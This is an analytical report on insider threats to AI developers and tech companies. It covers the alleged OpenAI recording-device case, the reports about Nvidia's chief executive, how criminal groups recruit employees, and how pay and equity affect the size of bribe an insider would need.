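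Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded the device had been there for about two days. People used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join the meetings.

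Prosecutors say he had prepared for this. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays allegations that he repeatedly queried a productivity tool about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. A new employee might ask any one of those questions innocently, but the alleged searches outside work are harder to explain. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that he allegedly used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would start when someone spoke, let a person listen live and encrypt its memory card.

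On 5 October, according to the complaint, he went into the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, and that it used its own models to help identify the device and who had planted it. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, notes that the device's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and that nothing released by the time of the article showed whether anyone had read them since. OpenAI's list does not include conversations, which were the only thing a microphone in that room could collect and are one of the most likely ways for algorithmic insights to leak.

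Prosecutors argued in a court filing of 18 October that Alfozan should stay in jail. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that his motive might have been to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

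He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby son left the country the day after his arrest, on business-class tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and refused bail on 19 October.

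His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before anyone installed a device, because the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview in November. The interview suggests he was not planning to flee, though he might have booked it long before he had any reason to leave.

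In November, prosecutors further alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026" (Slashdot, 2026, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*, quoting a CNBC report). Prosecutors said many of the recordings involved discussions of what may be trade secrets.

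If that description is right, someone must also have used another recorder or a telephone, because a device installed on 28 September cannot have made recordings throughout the month. The description would also weaken the argument about the tickets, since Alfozan could have bought them after the recording began.

In a motion for his release, however, his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The two positions are compatible, because a recording may contain a trade secret without proving how the person who made it meant to use it. Neither side has publicly identified a recipient.

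On 24 November Tse changed his mind about bail and set a bond of $1 million. Alfozan is putting up half and three old friends are guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. CNBC's account of the hearing, as relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), reports that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California, and that his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

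If the recording charge is true, Alfozan was a malicious insider, but it is unclear how he became one. The alleged job offers fit either a recruited employee or a self-starting insider who wanted something to bring to a new employer, as departing engineers in the commercial cases often did. He is least likely to have been a placed agent, on the present evidence, because he had been in the country for about 14 years before he joined OpenAI and nobody has alleged that anyone sent him there.

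The case also shows that some kinds of access are of little use to an insider. After 14 months at OpenAI, Alfozan could not enter the room where executives met. He allegedly used an ordinary building pass to get something it did not entitle him to, which would make him the second kind of insider in Bishop and Gates's distinction, usually the easier one to catch.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

A foreign service might also get information from someone who does not know the service is involved. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI developers train their models, and its co-founder Jensen Huang ran it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026, the company announced that its board would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him (Scripps News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026)).

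Huang told staff the same day that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but did not name the woman. The New York Times identified her as a Chinese business executive who used to work for Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, and reported that US intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. *What we know* (2026), an account of the affair on ChinaTechNews.com, adds that Megaspeed had been accused of smuggling Nvidia chips into China and had said there was no evidence for this.

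China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation a smear. President Trump said that the FBI was looking into the matter, and that Huang had told him he had "absolutely no idea" the person was a spy. According to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations*, Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. The board had only just opened its inquiry when it said this.

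On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect. It gave no reason. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) links his departure to two weeks of scandal, a reasonable inference from the timing.

Huang would be an unwitting insider if the woman was working for Beijing, he did not know it, and he told her something useful. Only Huang can say whether he knew, and no public evidence shows whether he told her anything useful. If the intelligence finding is correct but he said nothing of value, he was a target and no insider incident took place. If he shared confidential plans with someone he knew had no right to them, "negligent" would describe him better than "unwitting", whoever she was working for.

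A chief executive is an attractive target in either case. Software that looks for unusual downloads can't detect what an executive says at dinner, and few subordinates will question whom the boss is seeing. An executive probably knows less than an engineer about how to train a model, but more about which approaches the company has abandoned, what it will build next and how it is dealing with governments.

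### Allegations, findings and secrets

| Case | Established | Alleged or disputed | Secret known to have reached a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers | False identities, hundreds of employers, guilty pleas by accomplices | Access to export-controlled files | Wages certainly, secrets unclear |
| Xu and GE Aviation | Convicted of conspiracy and attempt | How much the engineer's talk gave away | Not established |
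| Abouammo, Twitter | Convicted as a foreign agent | None of importance here | Personal data about critics, on the prosecution's case at trial |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Left for Saudi Arabia after Twitter confronted him | Looked up more than 6,000 users for the Saudis | Alleged, never tried |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | OpenAI found a recorder in an executive room | That he planted it, and why | None |
| Huang, Nvidia | The affair, the board's inquiry, the resignation | That the woman worked for Beijing | None |

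When the Justice Department announced the charge in the Alfozan case, the FBI's director spoke of secretly capturing discussions of "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting intellectual property from foreign threats. Six weeks later the judge saw only an eavesdropping case. Intelligence agencies may know more than prosecutors can present in open court, but they have been wrong about particular people before.

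### Nationality as a guide

Several of the people in these files had ties to the country that wanted the information. The argument for treating nationality as a warning sign is that recruiters use it to choose targets. Xu looked for engineers with a Chinese background because a trip home gave him a natural setting to approach them. A state can also put pressure on relatives who live under its control.

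Even if one group of staff is much more likely to include agents, nearly everyone in it can be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 staff have family in a hostile state, and that two of them work for that state, as does one of the other 9,000. Staff with family there would be 18 times as likely to be agents, yet 998 of the 1,000 would be honest. Those 998 are also the people the state is most likely to approach, and the company needs them to report any approach. They will be less willing to do so if they expect to become suspects.

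Screening by nationality would also miss many of the known cases. North Korean workers pose as Americans, Cherkasov posed as a Brazilian, and Abouammo was a US citizen. The engineer whom Xu cultivated was born in China, and his cooperation with investigators helped send Xu to prison.

Some American prosecutions of scientists over alleged links to China have failed. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, accusing him of sending China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. Other scientists explained that his emails described something else, and prosecutors dropped the charges four months later. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also targeted academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese links. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after a year, and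 a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

Conduct is better evidence than nationality. Millions of people hold the same passport as Alfozan and have never hidden a recorder. If a military official did buy plane tickets for Alfozan's family, that is specific to him, and a company or a court can reasonably ask for an explanation.

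### Which route is likelier

Placed agents far outnumber recruited employees, entirely because of North Korea, whose workers mostly wanted wages and mostly held ordinary remote jobs. Among operations that targeted particular secrets, recruited employees are more common in the files, and they reached useful material sooner. Cherkasov and Ji spent years preparing and reached nothing, while Abouammo was looking up accounts within a week.

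The files are biased, though, and probably undercount placed agents. A recruiter has to reveal some interest to people who may refuse, and some of them go to the authorities, as the GE engineer in effect did. A placed agent need never ask a colleague for anything. Suppose there are ten recruited employees and ten placed agents, and the authorities catch five of the recruits and one of the placed agents. The court files would then show five recruits for every placed agent. In Herbig's study of American spies, foreign services had recruited about a quarter of the most recent group. The study can't be used to correct the bias because it covers only Americans, so a foreign officer with false papers would not appear in it.

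Recruitment still seems the more likely route to a developer's technical secrets. Many employees know something valuable, so an intelligence service can choose whom to approach, and it may only need to offer them a well-paid lecture. The likelier route to model weights is less clear. Few people can copy them, so a recruiter has few candidates and a refusal does more damage. A placed agent would have to wait for that access, but the wait is shorter at a company that is growing quickly and promotes people within months.

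Alfozan's trial could add to this limited record. If evidence shows that he agreed to work for Saudi Arabia before July 2025, he would be the first publicly known placed agent at a frontier developer. If he agreed after that date, he would be a recruited employee. If he made no agreement, he would belong with Ding and the engineers who left for rival companies.

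## How ransomware and extortion groups recruit employees

Criminals also recruit employees, and do so much more openly than intelligence services. Ransomware groups encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Many now copy the data first and threaten to publish it, and some extortion groups don't encrypt anything. An employee can save such a group weeks of work by handing over a password or running a program on an office computer.

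### Advertisements, messages and prices

A recruiter may advertise on a criminal forum or the messaging app Telegram, write directly to an employee, or pay a broker to find one. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises an analysis of 85 records of this trade by the security firm Intel 471. Of these, 45 concerned recruitment, 15 involved somebody claiming to have an insider's access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that an insider would carry out. Some recruiters wanted people who would apply for a job at the target company in order to misuse the position, which would make them placed agents working for criminals instead of a state.

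Criminals ask insiders for different things depending on how they make their money. Ransomware groups usually want a login, a remote connection or someone to run their software. Extortion groups may accept screenshots or customer records. Fraudsters often want phone company staff to perform a SIM swap, which moves a customer's number to the criminal's phone so the criminal receives the customer's login codes. According to TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, the most valuable insiders are people who can approve a payment or restore an account, which an outsider could not do convincingly.

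Groups may offer insiders a fixed fee or a share of the proceeds. Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* reports offers of up to $15,000 for access to companies such as Apple and Coinbase. A fee suits a small job that the insider can repeat. A share of the ransom costs the group nothing if the victim refuses to pay, though it may sound far more generous than a fee.

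In 2021 the ransomware group LockBit changed the wallpaper on computers it had infected to a message promising millions of dollars for logins to company networks. LockBit already had access to those victims' networks, so it probably hoped to reach outside technicians who came to repair the damage and who also had access to other companies. No employee is publicly known to have accepted.

Lapsus$, an extortion group whose known members were mostly teenagers, had more success recruiting insiders. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that one of its leaders had used Reddit to offer staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". The group later advertised to its more than 45,000 Telegram subscribers for insiders at phone companies, large software and gaming firms, hosting companies and call centres. Microsoft, one of its victims, wrote that Lapsus$ had entered some organisations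 through employees or suppliers' staff it had recruited. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had carried out attacks for the group.

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an alliance partly named after Lapsus$, has continued that group's practice of recruiting employees. In October 2025 it sought access to call centres, gaming companies, hosting providers, telecom firms and companies that sell software online, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A month later it offered insiders at large companies a share of any ransom, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported.

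Nobody knows how many such offers there are. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) found 927 unique posts about insiders in October 2026 alone. Flashpoint drew mostly on Telegram and included general discussion and posts by people offering their services. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports that another firm, NordStellar, found 25 posts in a year, counting only dark-web posts that sought insiders.

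Flashpoint's analysts considered 15 of the October posts notable. In seven, criminals were trying to recruit an insider, and in the other eight somebody was advertising an insider's services. If those eight offers were genuine, some probably came from self-starting insiders looking for a buyer. But Flashpoint could not verify any of the claims, and a fraudster can pose as an insider and disappear with the buyer's money. Advertisements therefore show that criminals want insiders, but are poor evidence of how many they get.

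### The offer to a Tesla employee

One recruitment attempt in 2020 is unusually well documented because the employee reported it and the FBI recorded most of the later meetings. The details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), so they are the prosecution's version, though Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

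In July 2020 Kriuchkov, a Russian in his twenties, contacted an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory whom he had met four years earlier. He flew to the United States, went with the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe, and paid for everyone's activities. On 3 August, after an evening of heavy drinking, he offered the employee $500,000 to put malware on the company's network. A flood of junk traffic would distract the security team while the malware copied out data, and Kriuchkov's group would then threaten to publish the data unless the company paid.

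The employee asked for $1 million, and the group agreed. It hoped for a ransom of about $4 million, of which its boss expected $2 million. The malware would cost $250,000, and the group cut Kriuchkov's fee from $500,000 to $250,000 to help fund the employee's higher payment.

Much of the negotiation was about trust. The employee wanted $50,000 in advance, and Kriuchkov asked what would stop the employee from keeping the money and doing nothing. The group suggested escrow, in which a third party would hold the money until the job was done. It then agreed to an advance of around $10,000, but postponed the payment. Kriuchkov also offered to record a video of himself promising the $1 million, as a sort of contract. The employee would have appeared in it too, so the group could have used it to blackmail him into cooperating.

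To calm the employee's nerves, Kriuchkov claimed that an insider who had helped with an attack three and a half years earlier still worked at the targeted company. This is an example of social proof, one of Burkett's principles of recruitment. The claim may have been true, but Kriuchkov had an obvious reason to make it up.

A judge sentenced the recruiter to ten months in custody, nearly all of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 in restitution, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. His group lost very little because it had not paid the employee.

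### The approach to Joe Tidy

*'You'll never need to work again'*, by the BBC cybercrime reporter Joe Tidy, describes a much faster approach. In July 2025 a stranger on the messaging app Signal offered Tidy 15% of any ransom in exchange for access to his work computer, and soon raised the offer to 25%. The stranger, who said he worked for the ransomware group Medusa, expected to demand tens of millions. He also promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

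Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along. The recruiter, who seems to have mistaken him for someone with high-level access to the BBC's systems, asked about the network and sent him code to run on his laptop. After three days Tidy began to stall, and the group bombarded his phone with requests to approve a login. Approving one, even by accident, would have let them in. The BBC cut off all his access as a precaution, and that evening the recruiter apologised and said the offer still stood.

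The group first tried to recruit a malicious insider. When that took too long, it tried to exploit a negligent one. A company that treated bribery and login fraud as separate problems could easily miss that the same group was behind both.

The recruiter who contacted Tidy named a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider where he said employees had accepted similar deals, but that claim is also unverified. Most refusals probably leave no record, because deleting a strange message is easier than reporting it, and people who accept have strong reasons to keep quiet. The two best-known refusals came from an employee who reported the approach to his company's security office and a journalist who wrote an article about it.

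Refusals also matter less to an anonymous criminal than to an intelligence officer. Kriuchkov took a serious risk by travelling to Nevada, but someone who sends messages from abroad can delete the account. If only one employee in 500 would accept, a group that wrote to 1,500 would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Coinbase's support agents

Criminals bribed overseas customer support agents at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the agents had copied customer data but had not exposed any passwords or funds. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to transfer their money. The breach affected 69,461 people, according to a notice filed with the State of Maine.

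The group demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. According to *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025), Coinbase estimated the total cost of the breach at between $180 million and $400 million.

Some of the agents worked in the Indian city of Indore for TaskUs, an outsourcing company that paid staff there between $500 and $700 a month. A lawsuit on behalf of Coinbase customers alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the lawsuit also alleges that one agent and an accomplice recruited colleagues, including team leaders, and that the agent took as many as 200 photographs on some days. She could have made $40,000 on such a day, roughly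 five to seven years' wages.

TaskUs rejects the allegations and says that it found only two employees who stole data. The alleged price of $200 a customer is also hard to reconcile with the size of the breach, because the full set of records would have cost almost $14 million and the group sought a ransom of $20 million. The group may have paid $200 each for only some of the records, or expected to make most of its money by defrauding customers. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

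### The insider at CrowdStrike

In November 2025, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots of internal systems at CrowdStrike, a large security firm. CrowdStrike said that it had dismissed an insider the month before for sharing pictures of his screen, and that nobody had compromised its systems (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

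The hackers said the price was $25,000, but reports differ on whether they paid it. Unit 42 writes that they had agreed to pay that sum for access to the network. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* says they had already paid it for screenshots and cookies, which are small files that keep a user logged in. CrowdStrike did not say whether the insider was an employee or a contractor. The group soon posted a message to reassure other potential insiders, presumably because a dismissal at a well-known security firm was bad for recruitment.

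### Offers compared with likely gains

| Target | Person approached | Offer | Possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | Factory employee | $500,000, then $1 million | $4 million ransom | Employee reported it |
| BBC, 2025 | Reporter | 15%, then 25% of the ransom | Ransom in the tens of millions | Reporter refused |
| Coinbase, 2024–2025 | Outsourced support agents | $200 a photograph (alleged) | $20 million ransom, plus customers' money | Data stolen, ransom refused |
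| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Employee or contractor | $25,000, according to the hackers | Unknown | Screenshots published, insider dismissed |
| Brazilian bank supplier, 2025 | IT worker | Under $3,000 | About $100 million | Money stolen, worker arrested |

Tidy mentions the Brazilian case, in which police accused an IT worker of selling his login to criminals who then robbed a bank. The Brazilian press reported that he was paid about 15,000 reais. If that is right, he received less than one thirty-thousandth of the loss, while the Tesla employee would have received a quarter of the ransom.

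The largest offers in the table failed, and most of the known successful ones were small. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A support agent earning $600 a month may accept a sum too small to tempt an engineer, and may already view the records a criminal wants as part of the job. Criminals can also easily promise a million dollars when payment depends on a ransom they may never receive.

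Recruitment advertisements repeatedly mention call centres and phone companies. Retail was the largest identifiable sector in Flashpoint's October 2026 data, with 192 posts, compared with 69 for technology. Contractors can also pose a risk at AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord had gained access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with help from a member linked to one of the company's vendors. There is no public evidence that anyone paid that person. The group could use the model but is not known to have obtained its weights.

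### Whether criminals could profit from stolen weights

Some people doubt that extortion groups pose much of a threat to model weights, because the groups would struggle to use or sell them. A forum discussion described by ReliaQuest, a security firm, offers some support for this. Criminals there argued that building a capable hacking model would cost far more than most of them could afford. For most, misusing an existing model is more realistic.

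But a thief who has the weights does not need to build anything. Just holding a two-terabyte model in memory would take about 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $54,000 a month, which Kriuchkov's group could have paid out of a single successful ransom. Setting up an unfamiliar model without the developer's software might be harder than paying for the chips. Most criminals would also have little reason to try while they could misuse a commercial model through a stolen account or download an open one.

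Selling the weights is also difficult because a legitimate company could not openly use them, and any buyer could make copies and undercut the seller. States are the obvious customers because they have the money and computers and need not fear a lawsuit. Some already buy from criminals. Russian intelligence officers paid a Canadian hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into email accounts, and he pleaded guilty in 2017. In 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling stolen hacking tools to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. These cases show that a state can buy stolen material or access without recruiting the insider itself, although neither involved an extortion group selling AI secrets. An employee who sold a login to a criminal might never learn who eventually used it.

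An extortion group doesn't need to find a buyer for stolen model weights. It could publish a small part of them as proof and threaten to release the rest. A $20 million demand would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the developer would have a strong reason to consider paying.

However, the developer could never be sure that the group had deleted its copy. The group could collect the ransom and then sell the weights to a state, and it would have more reason to do so if the state offered more money. Coinbase refused to pay a ransom over stolen customer data, and a developer might also refuse.

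Criminals might also fear attention from the US government. After an attack in 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, the ransomware group responsible announced within about a week that it was closing. Stealing frontier weights could draw similar attention. This might deter an established group that wants a steady income, but would be less likely to deter teenagers who want notoriety as well as money.

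The argument that criminals lack the means is therefore a good reason to expect little demand for weights at present, but it does not show that nobody would steal them if an insider offered. The argument is weaker still for algorithmic insights, which people can read or publish without special computers. In May 2026 a criminal group offered to sell about five gigabytes of files that it said came from Mistral's internal code, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. The group evidently thought that an AI developer's code would sell, although the files were unverified and the offer followed an outside attack on widely used software packages, not a bribe.

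TrendAI, which sells security products, predicts that criminals will increasingly seek insiders at AI companies as those companies accumulate weights and training data. The industry counts from Intel 471 and Flashpoint can't confirm this because they don't separate AI developers from other technology firms. For now, an extortion group that wanted to pressure an AI developer would probably find it easier to steal users' conversations or internal messages than weights. It could start by approaching a support contractor, who may earn a small fraction of a researcher's salary and own no shares in the company.

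## Pay, equity and rival offers: evidence on financial motives

Engineers at the largest AI developers earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in salary, and often far more in shares. Having so much to lose could make them hard to bribe. But the competition for staff that pushes up their pay also increases how much a rival, a new company or a state will pay for their knowledge.

### Salary, equity and vesting

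US employers have to state a salary when they apply for a skilled-worker visa, so visa filings are among the better public sources on pay. Business Insider found that base salaries in filings from early 2025 averaged $387,500 for 14 technical staff at Anthropic and $292,115 for 29 at OpenAI. Both samples are small, and base salary leaves out bonuses and equity.

Equity usually takes the form of options, which let an employee buy shares later at a set price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. Employees earn either kind by staying at the company, often for about four years, in a process called vesting. Someone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Many companies have a "cliff", a first period of up to a year in which nothing vests. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according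 to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper also put OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

Vested shares in a private company can still be hard to sell. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. It had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so some eligible staff evidently preferred to keep their shares.

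### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the prospectus listed options on about 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At the offer price, these were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the $5.2 billion cost of exercising the options. The total may include awards to former staff, and it excludes shares that staff already owned.

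The typical employee has much less than the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early employees held more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cites another estimate that 400 or more held over $100 million. If all 2,800 still work at Anthropic, they make up about 53% of its staff, so the median holding would be a little over $10 million.

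A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a flotation, limits how fast staff can turn this into cash. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. More shares come off lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, though not all of them belong to staff. Fore writes that employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and the remaining releases run through the following year.

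A would-be thief who is dismissed would lose any unvested awards but could normally keep locked-up shares, which employees already own. None of the 1.03 billion restricted stock units had met its service condition on the day of the flotation, so they are the part of the pool that a dismissed employee would most clearly lose. At the offer price, they were worth about $16 million per current employee.

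Some contracts also let a company cancel vested equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them. A clause that let a company cancel equity only for proven theft would probably meet far less opposition.

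### Meta's offers

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers on that scale, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Both accounts may be biased, since Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate and Bosworth wanted to calm his own staff.

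The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first but joined Meta later in the year.

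Deitke came from a small start-up, so Meta was presumably paying for his ability rather than a frontier developer's secrets. When an employer hires from a direct rival, it can't fully separate the two.

### How large a bribe would have to be

A simple model helps compare the two effects of high pay. Suppose an employee would forfeit $10 million in equity if the company caught them selling a secret, and the chance of getting caught is 30%. The expected loss is $3 million, so a bribe must exceed that to be worthwhile, even before counting legal penalties. In general, the smallest worthwhile bribe is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what the employee would then lose.

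| Employee (illustrative) | Loss if caught | Chance of getting caught | Smallest worthwhile bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with $10 million in unvested equity | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| The same researcher under weak monitoring | $10 million | 5% | $500,000 |
| Researcher who would lose $43.9 million, Anthropic's average | $43.9 million | 30% | $13.2 million |
| First researcher, after half has vested and been sold | $5 million | 30% | $1.5 million |
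| First researcher, after all of it has vested and been sold | None | 30% | Any sum |
| Support agent who would lose a year's wages at $600 a month | $7,200 | 30% | $2,160 |

The $3 million figure applies only if the thief keeps the bribe even when caught. If the authorities would confiscate it, the thief has only a 70% chance of keeping it, so the bribe must exceed $4.3 million. Most people also dislike gambling with their savings. Economists often represent this by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Under that assumption, an employee who has $1 million outside the company and could keep the bribe even if caught would want about $4.2 million.

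Sums of this size would be too high for most criminals. The group that approached the Tesla employee hoped for a ransom of only $4 million in total. A state that wanted the weights of a frontier model could still pay, since even $13.2 million is far less than the cost of training such a model. High pay therefore protects a developer much better against extortion groups than against intelligence services.

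In this model, cutting the chance of getting caught from 30% to 5% lowers the bribe needed by the same proportion as taking away five-sixths of the equity. Employees act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be wrong. Ding copied files for a year without anyone at Google questioning him, and could reasonably have concluded that nobody was looking.

Once the shares have vested and the employee has sold them, the equity no longer deters theft, but the risk of losing a career still might. A researcher who expects to earn $1.5 million a year for another ten years has up to $15 million to lose if no developer will hire them again. A 30% risk of that loss would raise the bribe needed back up to $4.5 million. But a state or a foreign start-up can offer a job as well as money, and the job replaces much of the career that the thief would lose.

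People who start companies can have a financial motive to steal designs even if nobody bribes them. Suppose an engineer would own half of a start-up worth $100 million if it succeeds, and stolen designs would raise its chance of success from 10% to 20%. The designs would be worth an expected $5 million to the engineer, more than the expected loss of $3 million in the first example, and the engineer wouldn't have to find a buyer.

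Intense competition for researchers can also reduce theft. A company that can lawfully pay $100 million to hire a researcher has little reason to risk a lawsuit over files from that researcher's old job. The company still gains the researcher's know-how, which harms the former employer but is not an insider threat if the researcher breaches no duty. Hiring is much less useful for obtaining model weights, because someone who has worked with them cannot memorize them.

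### What the money shows in known cases

The terms Ding received from Rongshu do not look much like a cash bribe. The salary was about $178,000 a year, probably less than Google paid him in salary and shares combined, though Rongshu also offered a bonus and stock. He gained a senior title and a stake in a young company, and later started his own.

Google's shares trade publicly, so its staff can generally sell them as they vest. Only his unvested awards would have tied Ding to the company, and a start-up founder may be willing to give those up. Anthropic's staff will be in much the same position when their lock-up ends.

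Li's case looks closer to the model. xAI alleges that he sold about $7 million of its shares in the weeks before he resigned, and copied its secrets around the time of the last sale. If so, he had already turned a large part of his equity into cash he would keep even if he were fired. But people who intend to leave a private company have good reason to sell whenever they can, because they may not get another chance for a year. Unless we know how many honest leavers did the same, the sale is weak evidence of whether he planned a theft. It might still have given xAI a useful reason to review his recent downloads.

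Peter Williams, the defence contractor's manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, shows that a senior salary doesn't rule out selling secrets for money. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, less than 4% of the $35 million that prosecutors say his employer lost. He made the sales over a long period, so he had time to learn that the first ones had gone unnoticed.

Nobody has made public what salary or stake, if any, the alleged Saudi recruiters offered Alfozan. If they offered him a well-paid job in Riyadh, losing his career in California would have mattered less to him.

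### Need, greed and grievance

Money can motivate insiders who need it, who want more of it, or who feel cheated. High pay should prevent most theft driven by needs such as debt or a relative's medical bills, but some wealthy employees are short of cash. Someone with options on 120,000 Anthropic shares at the average exercise price of $2.91 would have had a paper gain of $9.6 million at the flotation, but would have needed about $349,000 to exercise them. An employee may also owe US tax on such a gain before selling any shares.

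Share sales therefore relieve financial need but also remove a deterrent. The first effect may well be larger for an employee with gambling debts who otherwise has no way to sell, while only the second matters for one who is financially comfortable and already negotiating with a rival.

People can want more money however much they have, and they tend to judge their pay by what their colleagues get. An engineer with $12 million may feel poor beside one who joined two years earlier and has $120 million. Equity depends heavily on when someone joined, but access to the weights depends on their job, so the newer engineer may have just as much access. A developer that relied on equity to keep its staff honest would therefore have the least protection against recent hires.

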